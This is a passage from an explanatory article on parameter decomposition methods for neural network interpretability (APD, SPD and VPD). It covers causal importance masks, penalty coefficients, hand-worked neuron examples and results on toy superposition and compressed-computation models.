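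The ratio of the simplicity weight to the minimality weight ranges from 0.7 to 10. The value of k also has no constant relation to the average number in use. For the 40-feature model, k is only half that average. This may be partly because the ReLU sets weak features to zero. In the pentagon example, a feature with a strength below 0.31 produces no output and needs no component. So even someone who knows the mechanisms and how often each feature appears cannot read the best k directly from the data.

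The table probably makes APD look more sensitive than it was. Braun and colleagues say that many of the differences did not come from rigorous comparisons, and that more uniform settings would probably have given similar results. In their experience, the learning-rate schedule, the number of steps, the batch size and p made little difference, while the loss weights mattered a great deal and k somewhat less.

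Five months later, Bushnaq and colleagues called k "hyper-sensitive" and wrote that APD recovered the known mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings. They also blamed a poor choice of k for what they now considered a wrong decomposition of the output matrix in the compressed computation model. According to both papers, APD needed extensive tuning, but the emphasis differs. The papers share three authors, so the difference is a revised judgement by the same people, made while they were presenting APD's replacement.

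Braun and colleagues hoped that larger networks would be easier to decompose, because they had fewer problems with their larger toy models and expected interference to matter less with more dimensions. However, the two-layer model had more errors than the one-layer model. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD struggled with a three-layer version, and they attribute this to its sensitivity to settings. They also report that APD failed on a superposition model with an identity matrix added in the middle.

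APD's memory and compute requirements make tuning harder. Each component has as many entries as there are weights to decompose. The one-layer compressed computation model has 100,000 such weights, so 130 components contain 13 million entries. In the worst case, the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights, so memory grows with the square of the number of weights. Braun and colleagues argue that restricting components to low rank and few layers would reduce the memory needed, and that training sparse dictionaries for every layer of a network might take even more resources than APD, though they give no measurements for either. Each combination of k and loss weights also needs its own training run, which took between 10,000 and 200,000 steps in their experiments.

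## How does SPD learn which subcomponents an input needs?

SPD works with much smaller pieces than APD does. Each piece, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix inside a single weight matrix. SPD stores only two vectors for each subcomponent: V, the direction it reads, and U, the direction it writes.

The language model in the VPD paper contains matrices of 768 by 3,072. An APD component would need a number for each of the 2,359,296 entries in such a matrix, whereas a subcomponent needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, about 614 times fewer. The APD component would also need entries for all the other matrices, for a total of about 28 million numbers.

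The subcomponents of a weight matrix should add up to it:

W^l ≈ Σ_c U_c^l (V_c^l)ᵀ

A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank. The toy model of superposition requires this, because its W has rank two but five mechanisms. Using many subcomponents is practical because each one is small. For the matrix above, 3,072 subcomponents take 11.8 million numbers, five times as many as the matrix itself, while the same number of full-sized pieces would take 7.2 billion.

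SPD has no simplicity loss, because every subcomponent already has the lowest possible rank and stays within one matrix. The drawback is that SPD splits a mechanism of higher rank, or one that spans several layers, into several subcomponents that someone has to group afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues could group them by eye in the SPD paper because they knew the mechanisms of their toy models.

### A definition based on ablation

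The causal importance of a subcomponent is a number g between 0 and 1, with a separate value for each input. Multiplying the subcomponent by any factor from g to 1 should leave the output approximately unchanged. We can therefore reduce or remove the subcomponent if g is 0, reduce it by up to 5% if g is 0.95, and must keep it whole if g is 1.

Each subcomponent can take any value in its own range, independently of the others, and the output must stay the same for every combination.

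To express this as a formula, we need a factor that can take any value between g and 1. Let r be a number between 0 and 1, called the source. At r = 0 the factor should be g, and at r = 1 it should be 1. The straight line between these two points is

m = g + (1 − g)r

This factor m is the mask. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, for example, the mask is 0.6. When g is 1, the mask is 1 for every r, and when g is 0, the mask equals r. The full condition is then

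f(x | W′(x, r)) ≈ f(x | W) for every r, with W′^l(x, r) = Σ_c m_c^l(x, r) · U_c^l (V_c^l)ᵀ

r contains one source for each subcomponent. If every importance is 0 or 1, this is Braun and colleagues' strict definition of inactivity, applied to subcomponents. Values between 0 and 1 cover inputs that need part of a subcomponent.

Goodfire's post *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares SPD to Jenga, where players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it. SPD's condition is stricter, because the tower would also have to stand with blocks pulled only halfway.

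### Why the masks differ from the importances

Using g itself as the mask would be simpler, but it would test only one combination per input and let the importances do part of the network's computation.

The artificial neuron from earlier, f = ReLU(θx − 1), shows how. Its weight θ = 0.5 is the sum of A = 2 and B = −1.5. For the input x = 4, the output is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. If we multiply A by 0.25 and B by 0, the weight is still 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the output doesn't change. A method that used importances as masks could therefore report importances of 0.25 and 0, although changing either component alone changes the output on this input.

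Under SPD's condition, importances of 0.25 and 0 also permit masks of 1 and 0. Those masks give an output of 7 instead of 1, so the condition rejects these importances. Only an importance of 1 for both components satisfies the condition exactly.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that a decomposition trained on the reconstruction error with masks equal to g can easily bring that error close to zero. They therefore monitor this error during training but leave it out of the loss. They similarly criticise older methods that learn masks and then ablate with those same masks, because methods that never test partial ablations are unlikely to find mechanistically faithful parts.

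In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD. They kept the random masks but added a second loss, computed with each mask set to its subcomponent's importance. They say that the random masks give a noisier training signal and that the added loss helps training converge. Their approach is compatible with the warning in the VPD paper, because the random masks still test other combinations. But a low value of the added loss is weak evidence for the decomposition, since training minimises it directly.

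### Testing random combinations

There are infinitely many permitted combinations of masks, so SPD tests a random sample. It draws each source r uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes each mask uniform between g and 1. It then runs the network with the masked weights and measures how far the output is from the target model's output. The stochastic reconstruction loss is the average over S such draws:

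L_stochastic = (1/S) · Σ_s D( f(x | W′(x, r^(s))), f(x | W) )

D again measures distance. For language models it can be the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. One draw per input was enough in the SPD paper's experiments. This still adds up over a training run, to about 61 million draws for the one-layer compressed computation model (30,000 steps with 2,048 inputs each).

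This loss is noisy because every subcomponent in the network has a random mask at the same time. SPD therefore adds a layerwise version, which masks one weight matrix at a time and keeps the original weights everywhere else:

L_layerwise = (1/(L·S)) · Σ_l Σ_s D( f(x | W^1, …, W′^l(x, r^(l,s)), …, W^L), f(x | W) )

L is the number of weight matrices. SPD still measures the error at the network's output, so the loss does not require the masked matrix to reproduce its original activations.

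Adding the layerwise loss should not change the best solution much. If the subcomponents sum to the original weights, keeping a matrix intact is the same as setting all of its sources to 1, a combination the first loss already covers. But random draws almost never produce that combination. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues recall that the two losses worked better together than either alone, and they attribute this to the greater variety of ablations.

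The layerwise loss needs a separate forward pass for every matrix. For the VPD paper's language model, which has 24 decomposed matrices, each draw of random masks would take 25 masked passes (24 for the layerwise loss and one for SPD's other reconstruction loss), plus one pass through the target model. This is a lot of computation, but unlike the computation for APD's attributions, it does not grow with the number of outputs. VPD needs fewer passes because it combines SPD's two losses into one that masks a random selection of matrices in a single pass.

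### The causal importance function

SPD trains a causal importance function to predict the subcomponents' importances, because measuring them directly would take far too many ablations.

In the SPD paper, this function is a collection of very small neural networks, one for each subcomponent. Each takes a single number as input, the subcomponent's inner activation:

h = V · a

Here a is the vector of activations that the target model feeds into the weight matrix. The inner activation h measures how strongly the current input appears along the direction that the subcomponent reads. The small network passes h through one hidden layer, usually with 16 neurons, and produces one number. A hard sigmoid then changes this number to 0 if it is negative and to 1 if it is above 1, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a hard sigmoid because an ordinary sigmoid approaches 0 and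 1 but never reaches them.

The toy model with five features shows why the inner activation alone can be enough for the small network to predict a subcomponent's importance. The subcomponent for the first feature reads only the first input, so its inner activation is proportional to that feature's strength. When the feature appears alone, the subcomponent's importance should be 0 below the threshold strength of 0.31. Above it, reducing the subcomponent lowers the output, so the exact importance is 1. The small network therefore only has to learn a step from 0 to 1 at the inner activation that corresponds to this threshold.

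With 16 hidden neurons, such a network has 49 trainable numbers. That is far fewer than the 1,050 in a subcomponent of the one-layer compressed computation model, but more than the seven in a subcomponent of the five-feature model.

SPD could use any other predictor, including a much more complex one. In sparse dictionary learning, a complex encoder might compute a feature that the target model doesn't represent. Bushnaq and colleagues are less concerned about this in SPD. The predictions only set the range of the masks, and SPD tests that range by running the masked network.

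### One training step

The SPD paper's pseudocode sets out a training step in this order:

1. Take a batch of inputs.
2. Run the target model on them, and store its outputs and the activations that enter each weight matrix.
3. Compute the faithfulness loss, as in APD.
4. Compute every inner activation and feed it to the corresponding importance network.
5. Compute the penalty on the importances. Without it, SPD could set every g to 1 and never ablate anything.
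6. Draw a random source for each subcomponent on each input, and calculate the masks.
7. Run the network with all matrices masked, and compare its outputs with those from step 2.
8. Repeat the comparison with only one matrix masked, once for each matrix.
9. Add up the weighted losses, and use the gradient to update U, V and the importance networks.

Step 8 of the pseudocode uses the unmasked sum of subcomponents for the other matrices, while the formula for the layerwise loss uses the original weights. The two are identical once the subcomponents sum exactly to the original weights.

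The gradients show how SPD can correct a mistake. For one subcomponent, let a now stand for the activations entering its matrix in the masked network, and let δ be the gradient of the reconstruction loss with respect to the matrix's output. The chain rule gives

- gradient for U = m · (V · a) · δ
- gradient for V = m · (U · δ) · a
- gradient for g = (1 − r) · (U · δ) · (V · a)

V receives a second gradient contribution through the importance network, because V determines that network's input. g has a gradient because the mask is calculated from g and a separately drawn r. This is called the reparametrisation trick.

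Suppose SPD has wrongly given a subcomponent an importance g of 0. Its mask is then r, which is almost never exactly 0, so U and V still receive gradients. If the mask were equal to g, they would receive no gradient from the reconstruction loss, just as an unselected component in APD receives none from this kind of loss. Christensen and Smith say random masks have two purposes, to let such subcomponents keep receiving gradients and to make g a lower limit on how far one can reduce the subcomponent.

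An importance that has fallen to 0 must also be able to rise again. An ordinary hard sigmoid is flat when the small network's output is negative, so no gradient would get through. SPD therefore gives the sigmoid a slope of 0.01 below 0 when it computes the masks. For the penalty, it instead uses a sigmoid with a slope of 0.01 above 1, so that the penalty can still lower outputs above 1.

The first of these slopes permits slightly negative masks, because it turns a raw value of −2 into an importance of −0.02. Bushnaq and colleagues had reasoned that this was harmless, because one can usually scale an unneeded subcomponent below zero too. In the VPD paper, they report that negative masks caused instabilities. For negative raw values, VPD sets the importance to exactly 0 in the forward pass, but still lets a small gradient through when that gradient would raise the value.

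### The neuron with two components

The artificial neuron gives a case where we can work out the importances by hand. Its output for x = 1 is 0, and its masked version is

ReLU(2·m_A − 1.5·m_B − 1)

For the output to stay at 0, the expression inside the ReLU must not be positive for any permitted pair of masks:

2·m_A − 1.5·m_B − 1 ≤ 0 for all m_A from g_A to 1 and all m_B from g_B to 1

The left side is largest when A is whole and B is as small as its importance allows, so m_A = 1 and m_B = g_B. This gives

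2 − 1.5·g_B − 1 ≤ 0, and therefore g_B ≥ 2/3

Nothing constrains g_A, because A's mask can be 1 whatever g_A is. The smallest importances are g_A = 0 and g_B = 2/3. At two thirds of its strength, B contributes −1, which is just enough to keep the neuron off when A's mask is 1.

Gradient attribution gave both components a score of zero on this input, but SPD can find the problem because it tries other masks. If both importances start at 0, one draw in six turns the neuron on. For example, sources of 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B give

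2 × 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.5

The output should be 0, so the squared error is 0.25. Its gradient is 0.2 for g_A and −1.2 for g_B. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this draw pushes g_B up and g_A down. When g_B is above 2/3, no draw produces an error. Just below 2/3, errors are rare and small, so random draws enforce the inequality less firmly. This is one reason VPD adds worst-case masks.

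SPD can also change A and B themselves. The gradient of the squared error is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, so lowering A and raising B by the same amount reduces the error and keeps their sum at 0.5. Once A has fallen to 1 and B has risen to −0.5, no combination of masks can turn the neuron on for this input, so both importances can be 0. The same loss therefore trains the importances and moves the decomposition towards pieces that do not have to cancel each other.

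Because SPD tests subcomponents separately, it can count two that cancel as needed even when both could be removed together. If A and B always shared a single mask m, the neuron would compute ReLU(0.5·m − 1), which is 0 for every m, so neither would be needed. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that testing rank-one pieces separately is stricter than testing the groups they later form. They don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

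### Later layers and self-repair

A single inner activation does not always contain enough information to predict importance. Suppose a subcomponent's output h, between 0 and 1, goes to a neuron in a later layer that computes ReLU(h − 10c), where c is 0 or 1 depending on another part of the input. The input needs the subcomponent only when c is 0, because the neuron is off when c is 1. The importance network receives the same inner activation in both cases, so it must make the same prediction. If it predicts 1, SPD counts the subcomponent as needed even when c is 1, and if it predicts 0, the reconstruction fails when c is 0.

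In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that information from later layers may be necessary, and that without it some subcomponents will be active unnecessarily. They suggest using functions that take input from the whole network, as VPD later did. The error in this example comes from the predictor, so a better predictor would remove it without changing the definition of causal importance.

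Self-repair raises a question about the definition of causal importance. In some networks, later parts compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a subcomponent can then be causally important even though the output does not causally depend on it, meaning that the output would have been the same without it.

A small example makes the difference concrete. Let two subcomponents contribute a and b, both equal to 1 in the intact network, and let the later layers compute

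output = a + ReLU(b − a)

In the intact network, the output is 1 and the ReLU term is 0, so b is only a backup. If we remove the first subcomponent, a falls to 0, the ReLU term rises to 1, and the output is still 1. The output therefore does not causally depend on the first subcomponent. If we remove both subcomponents, the output is 0, so their importances cannot both be 0.

An importance of 1 for the first subcomponent and 0 for the second meets SPD's condition, because with a = 1 the output is 1 for any b between 0 and 1. The reverse assignment also meets it, because with b = 1 the output is a + (1 − a) = 1 for any a between 0 and 1. Both assignments have the same total importance and so the same penalty, which means SPD could identify the backup as the needed part even though the intact network did not use it. Christensen and Smith make the more general point that ablations are "not truly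 causal", because their effects depend on interactions within the model.

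## How does SPD's importance penalty work, and how strong should it be?

The reconstruction losses alone don't push the importances down. If every importance were 1, SPD would never ablate anything, so the masked network would reproduce the target model's output perfectly, but we would learn nothing about which subcomponents an input can do without.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore penalise importances above 0 with the importance-minimality loss:

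L_importance(x) = Σ_l Σ_c |g_c^l(x)|^p

The sum covers every subcomponent c of every weight matrix l, and p is a positive number. In their experiments, the full loss is

L = L_faithfulness + L_stochastic + L_layerwise + β · L_importance

where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

APD's k fixes how many components a batch uses, whereas β sets how heavily SPD penalises each important subcomponent. SPD can therefore treat no subcomponents as important for an input with no features, and as many as needed for an input with four, without reducing the number available to the rest of the batch.

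The penalty also favours mechanisms within single layers. A function that spans two layers needs at least one subcomponent in each, so it receives at least twice the penalty of a function in one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest looking for losses that have less of it.

### What the exponent changes

As p approaches 0, the penalty approaches a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance. At p = 1 it is the sum of the importances, and at p = 2 small importances add very little to it.

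Suppose a subcomponent adds an amount s to an output, and the rest of the network stays intact. Its mask is drawn uniformly between g and 1, so the average squared error is s²(1 − g)²/3. The last two columns of the table give the g that minimises this error plus the importance penalty βg^p, with β = 0.01.

| p | Penalty for one importance of 1 | Penalty for two importances of 0.5 | Best g if s = 1 | Best g if s = 0.05 |
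|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.985 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.52 | 0.994 | 0 |

A low exponent separates the two cases best, because it sets the minor contribution's importance to exactly 0 and leaves the major contribution's importance at almost 1. With p = 2, the minor contribution keeps a small importance, because the slope of g² shrinks to 0 as g approaches 0.

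But low exponents are harder to train with. At g = 0.01, the slope of the penalty is 0.02β for p = 2 and 6.3β for p = 0.4. If the importance function wrongly predicts a value near 0 early in training, a low exponent makes that mistake much harder to reverse.

VPD therefore changes p during training. Bushnaq and colleagues start at p = 2.0, where they found optimisation substantially easier, and lower it in a straight line to 0.4:

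p(t) = 2.0 − 1.6 · t/t_max

Here t is the current step and t_max is the total number of steps. In their language-model run of 400,000 steps, p fell past 1 at step 250,000. For numerical stability, their code adds a small constant to g before raising the sum to the power p. Without it, the slope at g = 0 would be infinite once p fell below 1.

### Why an exponent above 1 does not reward splitting

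In sparse dictionary learning, a similar penalty applies to the activations of the dictionary's features, and researchers normally keep p at 1 or below. With p = 2, a feature with activation 1 could split into two identical features with activation 0.5 each. Their sum would give the same reconstruction, but the penalty would fall from 1 to 0.5. Splitting the feature into ten would reduce the penalty to 0.1.

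Bushnaq and colleagues found that their penalty still lowered importances with p above 1. They believe this is because an importance measures how much of a subcomponent the network needs for an input, and does not contribute to the output as an activation does. If a needed subcomponent splits into two halves, the network needs both in full, so each has an importance of about 1 and the penalty doubles instead of halving.

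The simple case with s = 1 supports this explanation. With p = 2 and β = 0.01, the lowest loss for the whole subcomponent is 0.0097. If it splits into two equal halves with independent masks, the best importance for each half is 0.94, and the loss rises to 0.0187. Splitting lowers the loss only if β is above 7/6. At β = 7/6, the whole subcomponent's best importance has dropped to 0.22, so the penalty would be far too strong.

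### How large an effect should count?

With p = 1, the simple case has an exact solution. The best importance is

g = 1 − 3β/(2s²)

or 0 where this formula gives a negative number. The coefficient therefore sets a threshold, because the best g is 0 for any contribution with s² below 1.5β. With β = 0.01, the threshold is a contribution of about 0.12.

This gives a lower and an upper limit for β. Suppose the mechanisms an input uses contribute 1 each, while unused ones contribute interference of up to 0.05. The importance of the interference reaches 0 only if β is at least 0.0017. To keep the importance of the used mechanisms at 0.95 or more, β must be no higher than 0.033. Any β between these limits, which differ by a factor of 20, separates the two groups. If the interference were 0.2, the lower limit would be 0.027, leaving little room below the upper limit.

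Bushnaq and colleagues argue that any positive coefficient, however small, would make the desired decomposition the best solution under three idealised conditions:

- Different batches give no noise in the loss.
- The computer stores numbers with unlimited precision.
- Inactive mechanisms have no effect at all on the output.

Under these conditions, the desired decomposition and the trivial solution with every importance at 1 both reconstruct the output perfectly, so even a tiny penalty gives the desired decomposition the lower loss. In practice, noise and rounding can hide the effect of a very small penalty, and superposition breaks the third condition whenever interference reaches the output.

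### How the penalty affects the two-component neuron

The artificial neuron with components A = 2 and B = −1.5 shows that a small coefficient can still cause a large error. For the input x = 1, the exact importances are 0 for A and 2/3 for B.

Suppose A and B stay fixed, A's importance is 0, and g is B's importance. If B's mask is m, averaging the squared error over all of A's masks gives (1 − 1.5m)³/6 when m is below 2/3, and 0 otherwise. Averaging this over B's masks, from g to 1, and adding the penalty with p = 1 gives the loss for g up to 2/3:

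L(g) = (4/9) · (0.5 − 0.75g)⁴/(1 − g) + βg

The table shows the g that minimises this loss for each of four coefficients. The last column gives the neuron's output when A is whole and B has the smallest mask that g permits. The correct output is 0.

| β | Best g | Largest permitted output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 0.0001 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

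Above β = 0.139, the best importance for B is 0. As β decreases, g approaches 2/3 very slowly. When g is just below 2/3, errors are rare and small, so the average error grows with the fourth power of the gap between g and 2/3. Reducing that gap tenfold therefore requires a β about a thousand times smaller. In the simple case with s = 1, by contrast, β = 0.01 lowers the importance by only 0.015.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider the shrinkage of importances fairly harmless, because an importance only sets the lowest allowed mask and does not shrink the subcomponent's weights. This is reasonable for an importance of 0.95 that should be 1. But if B had an importance of 0.44, a researcher would wrongly conclude that removing more than half of B is safe. During training, SPD can reduce this problem by changing A and B until they no longer have to cancel each other.

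### The coefficient sweep

Bushnaq and colleagues tested several coefficients on the one-layer compressed computation model, whose 50 neurons compute 100 functions. After each training run, they set one input at a time to 0.75 and plotted the importance of every subcomponent.

The model has two weight matrices to decompose, an input matrix that feeds the 50 neurons and an output matrix that carries their results to the rest of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues expected the input matrix to have one subcomponent for each of the 100 functions. They were at first unsure about the output matrix, but came to see it as a single mechanism of rank 50. SPD has to represent this mechanism as 50 subcomponents, all important whenever the network uses the matrix.

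This pattern appeared at an intermediate coefficient. When the coefficient was too low, a single input made many subcomponents of the input matrix important. This did not worsen the reconstruction, because leaving extra subcomponents intact does not harm the output.

When the coefficient was too high, the importances of the subcomponents that an input needed fell far below 1, and the reconstruction errors became large. The output matrix also split into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one for each function, and many of these subcomponents had small importances for other functions as well.

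Such a split would lower the penalty. A single active function adds about 50 when it needs the whole output matrix, but would add about 1 if it had its own subcomponent there. However, the results of 100 functions share 50 neurons, so their directions overlap. A subcomponent that reads one function's direction will generally respond to others too, so ablating it changes their outputs. If the penalty is strong enough, the split could lower the total loss despite these errors.

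### Negative masks caused much of the splitting

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that much of this splitting came from a mistake in how SPD calculated its masks. The leaky hard sigmoid that SPD used for the masks let them fall below 0. VPD changed that sigmoid but kept the one for the penalty:

| Raw output | SPD, for masks | VPD, for masks | Both, for the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
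| −2 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |

A negative mask reverses a subcomponent's effect rather than just removing it. The penalty did not discourage this because it used the other sigmoid, which gives 0 for every negative raw output. A raw output of −50 would have allowed masks down to −0.5 without increasing the penalty. The optimiser could then have used a supposedly unneeded subcomponent in reverse, for example to cancel interference from other subcomponents. This might explain how negative masks encouraged splitting, though Bushnaq and colleagues report only that these masks caused instabilities.

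VPD instead uses a straight-through gradient, where the backward pass uses a different slope from the forward pass. When the raw output is below 0, the backward slope is 0.01, but only for updates that would raise the raw output. An importance can therefore still recover from 0, but this gradient cannot keep pushing the raw output further below 0.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that with this change, the splitting at high coefficients "largely disappears". The sweep is therefore poor evidence that a strong penalty breaks up mechanisms that belong together. They do not report that the low importances and large reconstruction errors also disappear, and the two examples above show that too strong a penalty lowers importances even without negative masks. In their experience with VPD, too high a coefficient still leads to "collapsed decompositions with poor reconstruction".

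### Choosing the coefficient in practice

The coefficients that Bushnaq and colleagues used in the two papers cover a wide range:

| Target model | p | β |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features | 1 | 0.003 |
| Superposition, 40 features | 2 | 0.0001 |
| Compressed computation, one and two layers | 2 | 0.00001 |
| Compressed computation, three layers | 2 | 0.000005 |
| Language model (VPD) | 2.0 to 0.4 | 0.0002 |

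The largest coefficient is 600 times the smallest, but the coefficients can't be compared directly because the right β depends on the scale of the reconstruction loss. If that loss averages the squared error over all outputs, for example, an error in a single output counts one-twentieth as much in a model with 100 outputs as in one with five. The language model uses the KL divergence, which has a different scale. The exponent p also varies, although Bushnaq and colleagues expect many values would have given similar results on the superposition models.

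Without a universal value, one has to judge a coefficient by the decomposition it produces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several checks in the SPD paper:

- The masked network should perform almost as well as the target model. For a language model, one can express the loss in performance as the amount of training compute that would make the same difference.
- The reconstruction error should be no larger than the interference one would expect from inactive mechanisms in superposition.
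- The decomposition should recover mechanisms that are already known. In a language model's embedding matrix, for instance, each vocabulary item should have its own mechanism.
- Most inputs should have at least some subcomponents with an importance of 1. Otherwise the coefficient is probably too high.

If a network has no known mechanisms, they suggest inserting one. A researcher could add an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, to one layer of a language model and check whether SPD recovers it as a single high-rank mechanism. This would test the coefficient inside the real network, but a coefficient that recovers such a simple mechanism may not suit the others.

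In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues draw on work with a language model to recommend leaving the schedule for p unchanged and tuning only the coefficient β. They fix the weights of VPD's two reconstruction losses at 0.5 each, so that β has a stable scale for comparison. They also track L0, the average number of subcomponents with nonzero importance at a token position. L0 usually starts high and falls as p decreases, so early in training they predict its final value from the importance-minimality loss. VPD's additional penalty on frequently used subcomponents also pushes importances down, so raising that penalty may require a lower β.

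At the end of the main run, the two weighted reconstruction losses added up to about 0.41, and the two weighted minimality penalties to about 0.22. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.0002, but the penalty sums over thousands of subcomponents, so it was still large enough to affect the trade-off with reconstruction.

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe β as "much more forgiving" than APD's k. The VPD paper calls β one of VPD's most sensitive settings. These descriptions are compatible because the SPD paper compares β on toy models with k, which is unusually difficult to set, while the VPD paper compares β with VPD's other settings. With SPD, researchers no longer need to know in advance how many mechanisms an input uses, but they still have to decide how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for using fewer components.

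### Does the faithfulness loss leave anything to decompose?

When SPD appeared, one reader objected that its faithfulness loss, which requires the pieces of each weight matrix to sum to that matrix, prevents the method from doing anything useful. The reader argued that if a matrix acts on more features than it has dimensions, this requirement will force SPD to return the whole linear map. In superposition, the same weights serve several computations, so one might expect the pieces for those computations to sum to more than the weights.

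Suppose a two-dimensional identity matrix receives five features whose directions form a regular pentagon. We could give each feature a rank-one piece that passes it on at full strength, but the five pieces would sum to 2.5 times the identity. Faithfulness requires them to sum to the identity itself, so each must shrink to 40% of its size. Each piece then passes on only 40% of its own feature, and the other four supply the remaining 60%. Every feature therefore needs all five pieces, so the importance penalty is lower with two pieces that together form the identity.

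Bushnaq and colleagues regard this outcome as correct for a purely linear map. An identity matrix acts on all features in the same way, so it contains one mechanism, and splitting it by feature would add detail that is not in the network. In sparse dictionary learning, a larger dictionary can keep dividing such a map into finer features. SPD's faithfulness loss prevents this because the extra pieces would no longer sum to the weights.

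One of SPD's developers answered the broader objection that networks also contain nonlinearities by pointing out that SPD measures the error at the network's output, after the nonlinearities have acted. SPD can therefore separate pieces whose interference is removed by the nonlinearities. In the five-feature superposition model, the five columns of W sum exactly to W, yet an input with one feature needs only one of them. The developer added that theoretical constructions for computing in superposition also have circuits whose weights sum exactly to the network's weights.

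The reader also doubted that SPD could find more subcomponents than the larger dimension of a matrix. The developer was confident that it could, but conceded that none of the paper's toy models showed this directly and cited only a very preliminary result from a tiny language model. A matrix can in theory contain that many. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a construction that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, although the importance penalty alone would not separate all 64. Their language-model results do not settle the question. The 24 decomposed matrices have 9,972 live subcomponents in total, fewer than their maximum combined rank of 18,432, but an individual matrix could still have more subcomponents than its larger dimension.

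The reader and the developer disagreed most about output matrices like the one in the compressed computation model. The reader thought such a matrix performs the most interesting computation, because it turns the overlapping results of 100 functions into separate outputs, yet SPD does not split it. The developer expects networks to use output matrices as single linear maps, because reading out each result separately would add a lot of noise. The reader expects trained networks to arrange their features so that interference is useful. The developer agreed that the compressed computation model was a weaker test than the team had hoped, so its output matrix cannot show which expectation is right.

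## Did SPD recover known mechanisms more reliably than APD?

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated APD's experiments on trained toy networks and added harder versions that APD could not decompose. They report that SPD found the expected mechanisms in every network, apart from small errors, and needed less tuning than APD. They give no result for the hand-built network with four trigonometric functions, on which APD had been most fragile.

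### Scores for direction and size

Both papers score their decompositions of the superposition models by comparing each column of W with its best match among the components. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average similarity of these best matches, and the mean L2 ratio (ML2R) is their average relative length:

MMCS = (1/n) · Σ_j max_c cos(P_{c,j}, W_j)

ML2R = (1/n) · Σ_j ‖P_{c(j),j}‖ / ‖W_j‖

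Here n is the number of features, W_j is column j of W, P_{c,j} is column j of component c, and c(j) is the component whose column j has the highest cosine similarity with W_j. If W_j is (0.6, 0.8) and its best match is (0.54, 0.72), the cosine is 1 and the length ratio is 0.9.

The right decomposition gets 1 on both scores, but so does a single component equal to all of W, which doesn't separate the mechanisms. SPD's rank-one subcomponents cannot equal W, but one of them could contain parts of several columns without lowering either score. Judging a decomposition therefore requires plots of the subcomponents as well as the scores.

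### Superposition with 5 and 40 features

Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for the model with 5 features in 2 dimensions. Five each learned one column of W, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The table compares SPD's scores with those Braun and colleagues reported for APD. The last two rows are for models with an extra identity matrix.

| Target model | Direction, APD | Direction, SPD | Size, APD | Size, SPD |
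|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity | – | 1.000 | – | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity | – | 1.000 | – | 1.031 |

The two methods hardly differ in direction. A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of less than 4 degrees. A high score is also easy to reach in two dimensions, where 20 subcomponents with random directions would already average about 0.98. Random directions would score much lower in ten dimensions, so the second row is better evidence that both methods found the right directions.

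SPD improves more clearly on APD in the size of its matches. The best ones are within about 1% of the right length, with almost none of APD's shrinkage. In the larger model with the identity matrix added, they are 3% too long, so other subcomponents must cancel the excess for the sum to equal W.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that SPD's results on the two original models held across training seeds, which set a run's random starting point and data, but they don't say how many seeds they used. The training settings they list for the two models differ only in the coefficient and exponent of the importance penalty. APD had needed a special change to its attributions to work on the smaller model.

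### Does the penalty keep splitting a linear map?

The extra identity matrix tests whether SPD divides a mechanism into ever finer pieces. It sits between the two uses of W:

output = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

The network computes the same function as before, but SPD now has another matrix to decompose.

In sparse dictionary learning, a larger dictionary could keep dividing such a map. For example, it could add an entry for each pair of features that occur together, so that an input with two features would activate one entry instead of two. Researchers call this feature splitting, and Braun and colleagues had claimed that the faithfulness requirement prevents it in parameter decomposition.

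A correct decomposition should have one subcomponent for each feature plus one for each hidden dimension. W needs one per feature. The matrix I needs one per hidden dimension, because a matrix of rank m cannot be the sum of fewer than m rank-one matrices. The total is 5 + 2 = 7 for the small model and 40 + 10 = 50 for the large one. SPD found this many subcomponents in both models and left the spare ones close to zero.

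This is good but limited evidence for the claim. Bushnaq and colleagues list the same penalty settings with and without the identity matrix, so they did not need a special coefficient to stop the splitting. But an identity matrix is a very simple linear map, and here it has rank 2 or 10.

The test also doesn't show that the two subcomponents of the small identity matrix always act together. Many pairs of rank-one matrices sum to I, including one in which the first matrix passes on exactly the first feature's direction and the second exactly the second feature's. Each of those two features then needs one subcomponent, and the other three need both. This is an average of 1.6 subcomponents per feature instead of 2, so the penalty favours such a pair. Someone who groups subcomponents by how often they are active together could then miss that these two form one mechanism.

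Bushnaq and colleagues call the new models "unmanageably difficult" to decompose correctly with APD, but they report no APD scores for these models and don't say how many settings they tried.

### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

In the one-layer compressed computation model, SPD's best run produced the pattern described earlier, with one subcomponent of the input matrix for each of the 100 functions and a single rank-50 block in the output matrix.

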